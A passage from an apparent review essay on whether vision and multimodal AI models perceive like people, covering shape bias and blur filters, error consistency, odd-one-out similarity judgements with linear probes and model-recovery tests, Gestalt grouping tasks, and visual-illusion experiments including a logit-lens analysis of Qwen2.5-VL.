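Shrinking images to 64 × 64 pixels is a less complete explanation for shape bias. Stable Diffusion and Parti scored 0.93 and 0.92 with inputs of 512 × 512 and 256 × 256 pixels, so something else must have raised their scores, and it could still be generative training. Stable Diffusion's compression may lose some fine detail, but nobody has shown that it loses enough to explain the model's score.

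The captions could also explain why Imagen has a higher shape bias than CLIP. The generators used a single caption per category, while the CLIP model in the first table averaged over 80 wordings. With one caption, CLIP's shape bias rose from 0.57 to 0.80, although its accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.55. Using one caption for both models therefore removes more than half of the difference in shape bias between them.

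To isolate the effect of generative training, researchers need models that are otherwise similar. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) comes closer to this by varying the mix of generative and discriminative training within one family of models. These models can refine an image for a few steps before classifying it. Refinement strengthened the shape bias under some mixes and pushed images towards texture under others, so generative processing doesn't always favour shape.

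Generative classifiers also differ from ordinary ones in ways not obviously connected with blur. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that diffusion classifiers depended substantially more on the background than an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder.

### Whether the blur imitates the eye

Wolff, Klein and colleagues propose that blur helps because people never receive all the detail in the image file. Vision scientists measure this limit by finding the lowest contrast at which a person can detect stripes of a given width. The inverse of that contrast is the person's contrast sensitivity. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual curve, which peaks at two to four cycles (pairs of light and dark stripes) per degree of visual angle. Sensitivity falls for finer stripes because of the eye's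 optics and the spacing of its receptors. It also falls for very broad stripes because the visual system suppresses gradual changes in brightness, which often come from the lighting.

Brief exposure moves the peak towards coarser patterns, so at the benchmark's 200 ms exposure the curve looks more like a low-pass filter. Wolff, Klein and colleagues used a formula published in 1979 to calculate the curve from the exposure time and the size of the images on the screen. They then looked for the Gaussian blur closest to this curve, giving more weight to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. The best match had a σ of about 2.5 pixels, the width that had also given the highest κ.

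They also used the calculated sensitivity curve as the filter, which gave OpenCLIP a κ of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from its score with the best blur. This is their strongest evidence, because the curve comes from experiments on detecting stripes and nobody adjusted it to raise κ.

One problem with treating contrast sensitivity as a picture of what people see is that it describes barely visible patterns. Once a pattern is clearly visible, its contrast looks about the same whether it is coarse or fine, which vision scientists call contrast constancy. *Unaltered Perception of Suprathreshold Contrast in Early Glaucoma Despite Sensitivity Loss* confirmed this in people with healthy vision. People with glaucoma needed more contrast to detect a pattern in the damaged parts of their visual field, but clearly visible patterns looked much the same to both groups. A filter based on sensitivity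 weakens fine detail even when that detail is clearly visible, so it probably removes too much of it.

The other problem is that OpenCLIP's own contrast sensitivity differs from that of people. Wolff, Klein and colleagues cite studies in which networks had sensitivity curves like those of people with unlimited viewing time, in which case a filter would only have to correct for the short exposure. But Cai and colleagues tested 45 models by measuring how much their representations changed when a striped patch appeared on a plain background, and none followed the human curve. OpenCLIP's responses were very uneven across spatial frequencies, so putting a human-like filter in front of it doesn't produce human contrast sensitivity.

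### The trade-off between accuracy and agreement

Blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 0.78 to 0.72, which matches human accuracy. Wolff, Klein and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and they calculate the highest κ that any model could reach at each level of accuracy.

For one person, κ can be written as

κ = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq),

where p is the model's accuracy, q is the person's, and r is the share of images that both get right. If p is fixed, the only thing that can vary is r, so each image that the model gets right adds a fixed amount to its average κ with the group. The best possible model is right on the images that add the most, which are roughly those that most people get right. (GPT-5 Pro derived the formula, and the researchers checked it.)

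Suppose three people each get two of four images right:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Person B | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| Person C | right | wrong | wrong | right |

Any two of the people agree on half the images, so κ between them is 0. A model that gets only image 1 right agrees with each person on three images and has an average κ of 0.5. Its average κ drops to 0.33 if it also gets image 2 right, to 0.17 if it gets images 1, 2 and 3 right, and to 0 if it gets all four right.

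On the real benchmark, the highest possible κ is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and the limit falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. This maximum is well above the κ of 0.43 between people, but it isn't a realistic target because the calculation uses each person's actual results, including careless slips, which no model could predict from the images alone.

Despite this trade-off, blur probably did not increase κ only by bringing the model's accuracy down to the human level. Average accuracies of 0.78 for the model and 0.72 for people would still allow a κ of up to 0.84, so the difference between them hardly limited OpenCLIP's κ of 0.28. The filter that kept only fine detail also lowered accuracy, yet κ was low. However, the benchmark calculates κ separately for each condition, and accuracies may differ much more within single conditions than on average, so matching accuracies could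 explain some of the gain.

### A shared early filter or an uninformative score

On one reading, the experiments reveal a real similarity. People and the model both classify images after losing fine detail, and the model's errors become more like people's once it has the same limitation. We would expect this from Firestone's advice to give machines human limitations before comparing them with people. The result with the sensitivity curve supports this reading, although contrast constancy makes it doubtful that the filter models the eye accurately.

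On the other reading, the experiments show that these scores depend little on what a model does after the first step. OpenCLIP's shape bias rose from 0.60, which reflects a clearly stronger preference for texture than people have, to a human-level 0.96 without any change to its weights. Someone who saw only the two scores might have wrongly inferred that they came from networks with different ways of recognising objects.

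The two readings are compatible. A shared early filter is a narrow form of internal similarity, and it is not evidence that the later stages are alike. Blur could in principle also make the later representations more human-like, since they depend on the input. Wolff, Klein and colleagues did not test this with brain recordings. Brain-Score, the usual platform for such tests, shrinks the benchmark's images by adding a grey border, which would interfere with the filter.

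The closest evidence comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They trained convolutional networks to rely more on chosen spatial frequencies by scrambling all the others in 30% or 50% of the training images. They measured how similar the networks' representations were to those in three regions of the human visual cortex, recorded with a brain scanner. Most of these networks were no more similar to the brain than ordinary ones. One of the networks trained to favour low frequencies became modestly more similar to two of the regions, but much less so than networks trained directly on brain recordings.

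The networks trained on recordings from higher visual areas also came to rely more on low frequencies. More human-like representations can therefore lead a network to rely more on coarse detail, even if that reliance isn't enough to produce such representations. Shao and colleagues suggest that choosing the frequencies teaches a network where to look but not what information to extract. However, they manipulated the frequencies during training, so their results don't show what blurring OpenCLIP's input at test time would do.

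Their paper also cites a result that seems to conflict with the idea that blur leaves the model with the detail people use. In that experiment, people's recognition depended mainly on a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, and noise at lower frequencies had little effect. In an image 224 pixels wide, a blur of 2.5 pixels leaves about 15% of the contrast at 28 cycles per image and almost none at 56. The disagreement is too large to ignore, although the two experiments may not be directly comparable, because the frequencies people can use also depend on how large the image appears.

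Longer exposures would help test whether blur works by imitating the eye. If it does, the best blur should become weaker as people get more time, because their sensitivity shifts towards finer detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues did not try this because people would make fewer errors, more of those errors would be lapses of attention, and people would have time to move their eyes around the image. *HumanVQA*, which asked people questions about images under several viewing conditions, gives a reason to expect different results for different models, although it did not test blur. The errors of the stronger multimodal models tended to match human errors most closely in a condition with longer viewing, while the errors of models that process the image without regard to the question matched most closely in a brief one.

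## Comparing judgements of which objects are alike

The name a system gives an object is weak evidence of how the system represents it. Two systems can both answer "cat" even if one represents cats as similar to dogs and the other represents them as similar to cushions. Judgements of similarity bear more directly on claim 4, that models and people form similar representations. Researchers usually collect these judgements with an odd-one-out task, in which the observer sees three images and picks the one least like the other two.

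### The THINGS judgements

The largest set of such judgements uses THINGS, a database of photographs of everyday objects. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) released the judgements in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets*. The set contains 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people made online about 1,854 objects, each shown in one photograph. Those objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, so people judged fewer than one in 200 of them.

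Asking people to pick the odd one out of three objects works better in some ways than asking them to rate similarity from 1 to 10, because people use rating scales differently and may not be able to put a number on how alike two things are. But many triplets have no obvious answer. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, almost everyone picks the candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra.

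To measure this disagreement, the researchers gave the same 1,000 triplets to many people and checked how often one person's choice matched the most common choice among the others. The choices matched about 68% of the time, with small variations between samples and methods of calculation, compared with 33% for random guessing. No model can predict individual choices much better than 68%, so this is the human-human ceiling for the task.

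When the same person saw a triplet twice, the two choices agreed 86% of the time. Some people may have remembered their first answer, since the repeat came only 16 to 20 triplets later. Even so, Hebart and colleagues think much of the disagreement between people reflects lasting individual differences, which a single model for everyone can't capture.

### From a representation to a choice

Researchers can test a model on the odd-one-out task without training it on the task. They compute the similarity between the model's representations of each pair of images, find the most similar pair, and take the remaining image as the model's choice.

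To get probabilities as well, researchers apply a function called the softmax. For images a, b and c, with S<sub>bc</sub> as the similarity of b and c,

p(a is the odd one out) = exp(S<sub>bc</sub>) / (exp(S<sub>ab</sub>) + exp(S<sub>ac</sub>) + exp(S<sub>bc</sub>)).

Suppose the similarity is 2 for the cat and the dog, 1 for the dog and the car, and 0 for the cat and the car. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add to 11.11. The model therefore picks the car with probability 0.67, the cat with probability 0.24 and the dog with probability 0.09. Dividing all the similarities by a number called the temperature makes the choices more or less predictable without changing which is most likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of picking the car rises to 0.87.

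Using the representation as it stands is called zero-shot evaluation. The alternative, linear probing, first fits a linear transformation to some of the human choices. Suppose a model has one unit that responds to animals and another that responds to green things:

| | Original activities | Animal unit × 3, green unit × ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Leaf | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Dog | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |

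If we multiply the activities unit by unit and add up the products, the lizard's original similarity is 4 to the leaf and 1 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. After the reweighting, its similarity is 1 to the leaf and 9 to the dog, so the leaf is the odd one out, as most people would presumably say.

A full linear probe can also mix units. It has one weight for every pair of units, so a probe for a representation with 1,024 units has about a million weights. Researchers test the fitted probe on triplets of images that were not used to fit it, which guards against memorising the answers.

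### Which training choices matter

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared many existing models with people, both directly and after probing. A model's accuracy on ImageNet correlated only weakly with its agreement with people, at 0.10 for direct use and 0.22 after probing. Larger networks agreed with people no more than smaller ones did.

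A network's training objective affected its agreement with people much more than its architecture did. Versions of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives got substantially different scores, while different architectures trained with the same objective got similar ones. Among networks trained without labels, those that learned to tell different photographs apart agreed with people more than those that learned only to match two versions of the same photograph, although the matching networks did better on ImageNet.

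Training data also affected the scores. After probing, image-text models and a vision transformer trained on a very large set of labelled images came closest to people, at 60–61.5%. The image-text models' training sets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but their size had little effect on the score, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data would close the gap to the ceiling. Avitan and Golan (2025) later tested several newer image-text models in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, and the best reached about 61%.

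Part of the gap exists because the models miss regularities in the human choices. A statistical summary of those choices, which describes each object by its position on a few dozen dimensions such as "animal-related", predicts about 64% of them, although it can't process images and so works only for objects that people have already judged. Models did well on triplets that depended on animals or food, and worse on those that depended on sport or royalty.

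Linear probes fitted to the THINGS choices also improved predictions for a different task, in which people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together. Without further fitting, the probes made the models' similarity matrices match the arrangements from two other studies more closely. The probes had therefore captured some aspect of human similarity judgements that was not specific to the odd-one-out task.

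### Retraining models towards human judgements

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) retrained whole networks, whereas a linear probe leaves the network unchanged. The millions of human choices covered only 1,854 pictures, too few for retraining, so the researchers used the choices to build a "teacher" model that could make such choices about any pictures.

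The teacher was SigLIP, an image-text model, with a linear transformation fitted to the THINGS data. The fit raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%. The training targets were estimated probabilities for each answer instead of single choices, so the teacher also learned how unsure people are. The teacher then sorted the ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters and labelled 10 million new triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.

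Finally, "student" networks learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives the three answers probabilities p and the student gives them q, training reduces

Σ p log(p / q),

which is 0 when the two agree exactly. For the cat, dog and car above, a student that gave each answer a probability of one third would have a value of 0.27. A penalty kept each student's weights close to their original values, so that it wouldn't lose what it already knew.

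The researchers tested the students on a new set of human judgements called Levels, from 473 people, with three kinds of triplet. These are the percentages on which a model chose the same image as the majority of people:

| Triplet | Original models | Retrained models | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 | 61.9 |
| Three images from one category | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 | 65.9 |
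| Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The original models were weakest when all three images came from different categories. An ordinary vision transformer, for example, placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. Retraining moved the lizards towards other animals. The models had learned to separate categories, as a classifier must, but had not learned how the categories relate.

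Two of the retrained scores exceed the human score. As with error consistency, this can happen when a model's answers are more typical of people than an individual's are. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because they are scored against the majority of all five people who saw the triplet, while each person is scored against the majority of only the other four, which is a less stable target.

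Retraining also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. On triplets from three different categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. The teacher had learned from estimates of human uncertainty but not from response times, so the agreement extends to a new measurement.

Agreement with people also improved on other similarity tasks, including rating similarity from 0 to 10 and arranging pictures on a screen. The networks also got better at some tasks that don't involve predicting people's responses. When they learned categories from a single labelled example each, performance improved for 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them. So the networks seem to have learned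 something useful from the human judgements about how objects are related.

This is evidence that retraining can make a network's representations more human-like, but not that they were human-like to begin with. The representations of networks first trained in quite different ways also became much more similar to each other after retraining. Their agreement with people then reflects the teacher they shared, and is only weak evidence about which original training methods lead to human-like vision.

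### When similarity depends on the context

All these models assign each pair of images a fixed similarity, whatever else is in view. People are more flexible: they group a horse-drawn cart with a canoe when thinking about transport, but with a dog when thinking about animals.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built a model that picks the odd one out of three images, using a fourth image as context to reweight the features it compares. In one example, with a deer as context, the model chose a canoe, as people did, while a version without context chose a dog. Adding context improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% across three types of network. It helped both the original networks and those that Muttenthaler and colleagues had retrained, so retraining towards fixed similarities had not fully captured human judgement.

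It is less clear how much this shows about context, because people in the experiment saw the deer surrounded by eight other pictures and chose the two most like it, rather than picking an odd one out. Born and colleagues then turned each response into triplets, each made of the two chosen pictures and one that the person hadn't chosen. A model that isn't given the deer lacks the picture that people compared the others with, so it was bound to be at a disadvantage. In a stronger test, people would compare the same three pictures with and without a fourth in view.

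### Whether the best-fitting model is the right one

Suppose a study fits linear probes to twenty models and one of them predicts people best. It is tempting to conclude that this model's representations are the most like people's. Avitan and Golan tested that inference by model recovery, which means generating data from a known model and checking whether the analysis identifies it. They used twenty networks of varied design and training:

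1. Fit a linear probe for each network to about 4.5 million THINGS choices, to get its best imitation of people.
2. Adjust its temperature so that its simulated choices are as variable as people's, with a ceiling of 67.8%.
3. Pick one network as the source and simulate its choices on new triplets.
4. Fit new probes for all twenty networks to these simulated choices, without using the weights from step 1.
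5. Check which network best predicts simulated choices about images left out of the fit.

If the inference is sound, the source should win. They ran this test 600 times for each amount of data, using each network as the source 30 times. A random pick would be right 5% of the time.

The source won less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, and less than half the time with 100,000, which is typical of a smaller experiment. Even with 4.2 million triplets, close to the size of the THINGS dataset, it won less than 80% of the time. Adding ten more candidate networks lowered the figure to about 70%.

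The analysis was also poor at identifying the source's general design. With the thirty networks and 4.2 million triplets, the winner and the source were both convolutional networks or both transformers only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A study of this kind could therefore easily conclude that transformers have a human-like representation when the data came from a convolutional network.

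The mistakes also tended to favour one network, a version of CLIP based on ResNet-50, which often ranked first when another network had produced the data. This network was also the best of the twenty at predicting the real human choices, but that is weak evidence that people's representations resemble CLIP's, because it often ranks first for other sources too.

### Why flexible fitting hides differences

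The lizard, leaf and dog example shows how this happens. Suppose a second model's original activities are (3, 1), (0, 1) and (3, 0), the same as the first model's after reweighting. Without reweighting, one model picks the dog and the other picks the leaf. If the second model produces the data and a probe is fitted to each model, the first model's probe can make its activities identical to the second's by tripling one unit and halving the other. Both models then predict the data equally well, so their scores no longer show that their original representations differed.

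Something similar happened with the real networks. These are some of their accuracies in predicting human choices, as the fit became more flexible:

| Network | Used directly | One weight per unit | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 47.8% | 55.8% | 59.6% |
| ViT-L | 53.7% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| VGG-19 | 46.8% | 52.1% | 55.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 45.7% | 50.8% | 55.6% |
| CORnet-S | 43.1% | 48.2% | 55.3% |
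| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9% | 39.9% | 50.7% |

Across the twenty networks, average accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, and the gap between the best and worst shrank from 17 points to 9. VGG-19, ResNet-50 and the brain-inspired CORnet-S finished within half a point of each other. Such small differences are hard to interpret because the data are noisy and the ceiling is near 68%.

Fitting also made the networks' similarity structures more alike. The correlations between different networks' tables of dissimilarity were typically 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting and much higher afterwards. Avitan and Golan found that the networks whose structure had changed most in the first fit were among the hardest to recover from their simulated choices. Those choices came from a representation that the fit had largely reshaped, and other networks could often be fitted to it more easily than the original network could.

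A rival network can outperform the true source, even though recovering the source's old weights would reproduce the target. The fitting procedure has to estimate those weights from noisy choices, and it penalises large changes. A network whose original structure is already close to the target needs smaller changes, which probably gives it an advantage. Having more units to weight did not explain the errors, because recovery was no better when the researchers reduced every network to 500 features.

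### What to do about it

Constraining the fit more tightly improved recovery, but the networks then predicted human choices much worse. Some flexibility is also reasonable because a network may contain the features that people use but weight them differently, and people themselves differ in their weights. A comparison without any fitting would count such a network as wrong.

The better recovery under tight fits also depends on a generous assumption. Avitan and Golan used the same degree of flexibility to produce the data and to analyse them, so in the simulations without fitting, the simulated "person" had exactly the representation of one of the networks. In a real study, no candidate exactly matches the human representation, and the best-scoring model may be only the least bad of the set. Passing a recovery test is therefore necessary for trusting such a comparison, but it isn't sufficient.

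They suggest three kinds of improvement:

- Change the images. Photographs unlike those used in the fit, or stimuli chosen to make models disagree, can separate models that a random sample can't.
- Change the fit. Researchers could allow only transformations that are biologically plausible or no larger than the differences between people. They could also forbid negative values in the fitted representation, so that features can't cancel each other out.
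- Change the models, so that a human-like structure emerges from training and needs little adjustment afterwards.

Anyone planning such a study can also run the recovery test on their own candidate models first, using the number of trials they expect to collect. If the analysis can't identify which candidate produced the data, its ranking of the models against real people is weak evidence of which one judges most like them.

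In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked multimodal models to rate the similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks on a scale from 1 to 9. They used the ratings to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space, with similar rocks close together, then rotated, shifted and stretched this space to match one based on human data. This fit has only 44 adjustable numbers (28 angles, 8 shifts and 8 stretches), compared with about a million for a typical linear probe. For GPT-4o, positions along the matched dimensions correlated with the human ones at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for red or green hue.

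Sanders and colleagues also used the spaces to predict how people who had learned ten categories of rock classified 120 photographs. They made the predictions with an established theory of categorisation that has only three adjustable numbers. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's answers better than the space from human similarity ratings did. This supports a shared structure more strongly than a good fit to the ratings alone, because the task was new and so little fitting was involved. Part of the models' lead may come from noise in the human ratings, since most pairs of rocks had only one or two. The researchers built the models' spaces from their answers, not their internal activity, so the spaces describe how those answers are organised. Many different internal representations could have produced the same answers.

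## Testing for illusions and perceptual grouping

Some human errors are regular enough for researchers to use as tests. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in fins, and the line whose fins open outwards looks longer, even to someone who has just measured both. If a model makes the same error, that is better evidence of human-like processing than a correct answer, because there are more ways to reach the right answer than that particular wrong one. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) compares illusions to error messages, from which a programmer can learn more than from a passed check.

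An illusion can provide stronger evidence of human-like judgement than a comparison of plain lines. Suppose a model judges length either as people do or in some other way. Both kinds of model would call two plain lines equal 95% of the time, so that answer favours neither possibility. On the Müller-Lyer figure, a human-like model might pick the line with the outward fins as longer 90% of the time, and the other kind 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, that answer would multiply the odds that the model is human-like by nine.

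The argument depends on models of other kinds giving the illusory answer only 10% of the time. If they give it 80% of the time, the factor drops from 9 to about 1.1. A model of another kind can give the illusory answer because it has learned from text what people report, or because any error on the test would match the human answer. Both problems have occurred in recent experiments.

### Grouping shapes and colours

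Gestalt psychologists in the 1920s described how people organise what they see into wholes. Two of their principles are closure (completing an incomplete shape) and similarity (grouping things that look alike). *More Accurate, Less Human*, by Athreya and Malladi, tests 45 models on four tasks based on these principles, using human data from earlier studies. Fifteen process only images, and the other 30 are multimodal models that answer in text.

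| Task | Images | Compared with | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a silhouette | 80 | most common answer of ten people | 86.5% (GPT-5.4-Pro) |
| Picking the odd colour out of three | 120 | similarity judgements by 20 people | 76.7% (GPT-5.4-Pro) |
| Picking the odd object out of three | 500 | most common choice in the THINGS data | 56.2% (GPT-5.5) |
| Counting the colours in a scatterplot | 40 | true number | 92.5% (BEiT) |

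The silhouettes also have correct answers, so the researchers could calculate accuracy and error consistency (κ). People were right on 71.9% of them, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Only four models reached the human-human κ ceiling of 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4-Pro (0.493). Newer models were not always more human-like. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but their κ values were only 0.329 and 0.389.

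These scores are imprecise because the test used only 80 silhouettes. The 95% interval for accuracy extends up to 11 points either side, and it lies clearly above the human average for only about a dozen of the 34 models. The intervals for κ are also wide, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the ceiling. The highest of 45 noisy scores is probably partly due to luck. The results support the claim that a few models are about as consistent with people as people are with one another, but not that any model is more consistent than that.

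Model rankings differed between tasks, with correlations from 0.15 to 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6 matched people on only 40% of the object triplets, compared with the 39% it would have matched by always answering "1". BEiT, an image-only network, was the least accurate of the 45 models on silhouettes but the best at counting colours. Athreya and Malladi therefore advise against describing a model as human-like without naming the task.

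The ceiling used for the object scores is 86%, which is how often one person repeats their own choice. But different people match the most common choice only about 68% of the time, so the best model's 56% is closer to human performance than the 86% ceiling suggests.

The counting task comes closest to testing for a characteristic human limit. People can distinguish only about 6 to 12 colours in such a plot, so a model that groups colours as people do should become less accurate around that number. None of the model families showed this pattern. The silhouettes test grouping less than the name "closure" suggests, because a filled silhouette already has a complete outline. Recognising objects from scattered fragments, as in the experiment by Lonnqvist and colleagues, requires the observer to fill in more of the outline.

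### Illusions that models may have read about

Famous illusions appear all over the web, usually with an explanation of what people see, so a multimodal model can recognise the Müller-Lyer figure and give the well-known answer without comparing the lines.

Ullman tested eight models with pictures that resemble famous illusions but contain no illusion. He redrew ten illusions, for example giving the Müller-Lyer lines obviously different lengths and replacing the ambiguous duck-rabbit with an ordinary duck. The strongest models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, usually recognised the real illusions, but they also treated most of the look-alikes as illusions. When the question called the picture a visual illusion, they treated nearly all the look-alikes as illusions. They also reported illusions in some of the plain pictures he included to check basic competence.

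These mistakes cast doubt on the same models' human-like answers to the real illusions. If a model calls two clearly unequal lines equal because the picture looks familiar, familiarity may also explain its answer to the original illusion. Ullman used only one look-alike per illusion, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested, but later work has found the same problem.

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) altered 27 classic illusions so that the correct answer changed, for instance from "same" to "different". They counted a model as right only if it correctly answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?". GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.7% on the originals to 4.5% on the altered versions. When the researchers removed the parts that cause the illusion, the same alterations lowered its accuracy from 96.6% to 52.2%. A drop about half as large therefore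 occurred without any illusion, perhaps because the model had trouble detecting some of the differences.

The drop with the illusion was 1.97 times the drop without it for GPT-5, but 1.01 times for Claude Opus 4.1. Familiarity with the figures seems to explain much of GPT-5's failure, but not every model's.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the altered versions and fell by 84 points on the originals. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. However, the numbers would look similar if the model had simply switched from mostly answering "same" to mostly answering "different". Careful measurement should have kept accuracy high on the originals, unless the model had started to experience something like the illusion.

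More targeted help can work better. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly for 90.5% of 630 pictures of seven types of illusion, after the researchers processed the images and wrote a prompt for each type.

### New drawings of old illusions

A good test needs pictures for which the memorised answer differs from the one the illusion produces. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, drew 25 illusions in three versions: the normal illusion, a reversed one, and a control without the parts that cause the effect. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the fins make the other line look longer. A model that always answers "top" would therefore match the illusion on only half of the normal and reversed images.

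Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 460,800 answers to questions about visual illusions, with and without extended reasoning. When asked a factual question, such as which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When asked how the picture looked, both models often gave the illusory answer, even after the prompt had stated the truth. In that condition, Sonnet with reasoning chose the illusory side in 85% of the cases where it picked a side (95% interval 74–96%), and in all such cases for the Müller-Lyer figure.

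This shows that many of the answers depended on the details of the picture, but not that the models' vision works like a person's. A model may have learned the rule that the line with outward fins looks longer, then found those fins in the reversed drawing and applied the rule, without any distortion in how it represents length. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe such figures, and that the data can't distinguish this from a human-like illusion.

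Some answers seemed to come only from recognising the figure. In the Kanizsa triangle, discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't there. As a control, Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which removes the effect for people, but the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time. They made the same kind of mistake on three other figures, and Haiku did so on a fifth.

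### An illusion that models don't recognise

Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, avoided famous illusion figures. Their picture shows a circle at the lower left containing a short line that rises at 23.5° from the horizontal, and a column of eleven dots at the right edge. Observers judge which dot the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top dot, but most people choose a much lower one.

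The researchers first tested whether models could name the illusion. Four models failed in all 80 attempts, although Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named three classic illusions every time. The models were therefore unlikely to be reproducing a description of this particular figure.

In the main experiment, 131 people and five models answered two separate questions, counting the dots from the top and from the bottom. The researchers combined the answers into an

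Illusion Index = ((dot from top − 1) + (11 − dot from bottom)) / 2,

which is 0 for a correct response and 10 for the largest possible error. The last row of the table gives the averages expected from random guessing:

| Observer | Dot from top | Dot from bottom | Illusion Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
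| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |
| Random guessing | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Only six of the 131 people correctly chose the top dot when counting from the top, and the models did so in 2 of 299 trials. All five models erred in the same direction as people, but this is weak evidence. No dot lies above the correct one, so any error, including one from a random guess, would be in that direction.

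The size of the errors is more informative. Three of the models have an index close to 5, the value expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also gave nearly the same number whichever end it counted from. If it had picked the fifth dot from the top, it should have answered "seventh" when counting from the bottom, but it usually gave a number near five again. People picked a dot somewhat above the middle in both counts, so the line did guide them. Gemini and GPT-5.5 Instant did more than guess, but their errors were larger than people's.

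### Following the answer through the model

Qwen2.5-VL-32B's weights are public, so Watanabe and colleagues could look for the source of its error. Its vision encoder turns the picture into patterns of activity, which a 64-layer language model uses to produce the answer.

The researchers used linear probes to test whether the encoder preserves the line's angle. These probes estimate a property of the picture itself from a weighted sum of unit activities, unlike the probes fitted to people's odd-one-out choices. The researchers drew 68 pictures, four versions of each of 17 angles, and predicted the angle in each picture using a probe fitted to the other 67. The predictions accounted for 98.5% of the variation in angle (R² = 0.985) and were off by 2.2° on average. Another probe estimated the correct dot to within about 0.6 dots on average, while the model's own answers were off by four to six.

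The test was easier than it sounds because the fit always included three pictures with the same angle. Still, the encoder clearly passes on enough information for a much better answer. A probe can't show whether the language model uses that information. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that probes can rely on features that play no part in a model's performance.

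The next step was to follow the answer through the language model with a method called the logit lens. Each layer adds an update to a running pattern of activity, h:

h<sub>next</sub> = h + update(h).

After the last layer, a fixed final step converts h into a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The logit lens applies that step after earlier layers to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there.

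Watanabe and colleagues started the model's reply in four ways and measured the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 as the continuation. These are the probabilities after the last layer:

| Start of the reply | "1" | "5" |
|---|---|---|
| The line would hit the | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| The line would hit dot number | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| The topmost dot is the | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| The number five is the | 0.03 | 0.86 |

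With both replies about where the line would hit, the correct digit, "1", became the most probable in roughly layers 35 to 45, reaching a probability of 0.40–0.50. Later layers replaced it with digits around 5. With the reply about the topmost dot, "1" remained the most probable through the final layer. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the model forms the correct answer and then overwrites it when it has to make a visual judgement.

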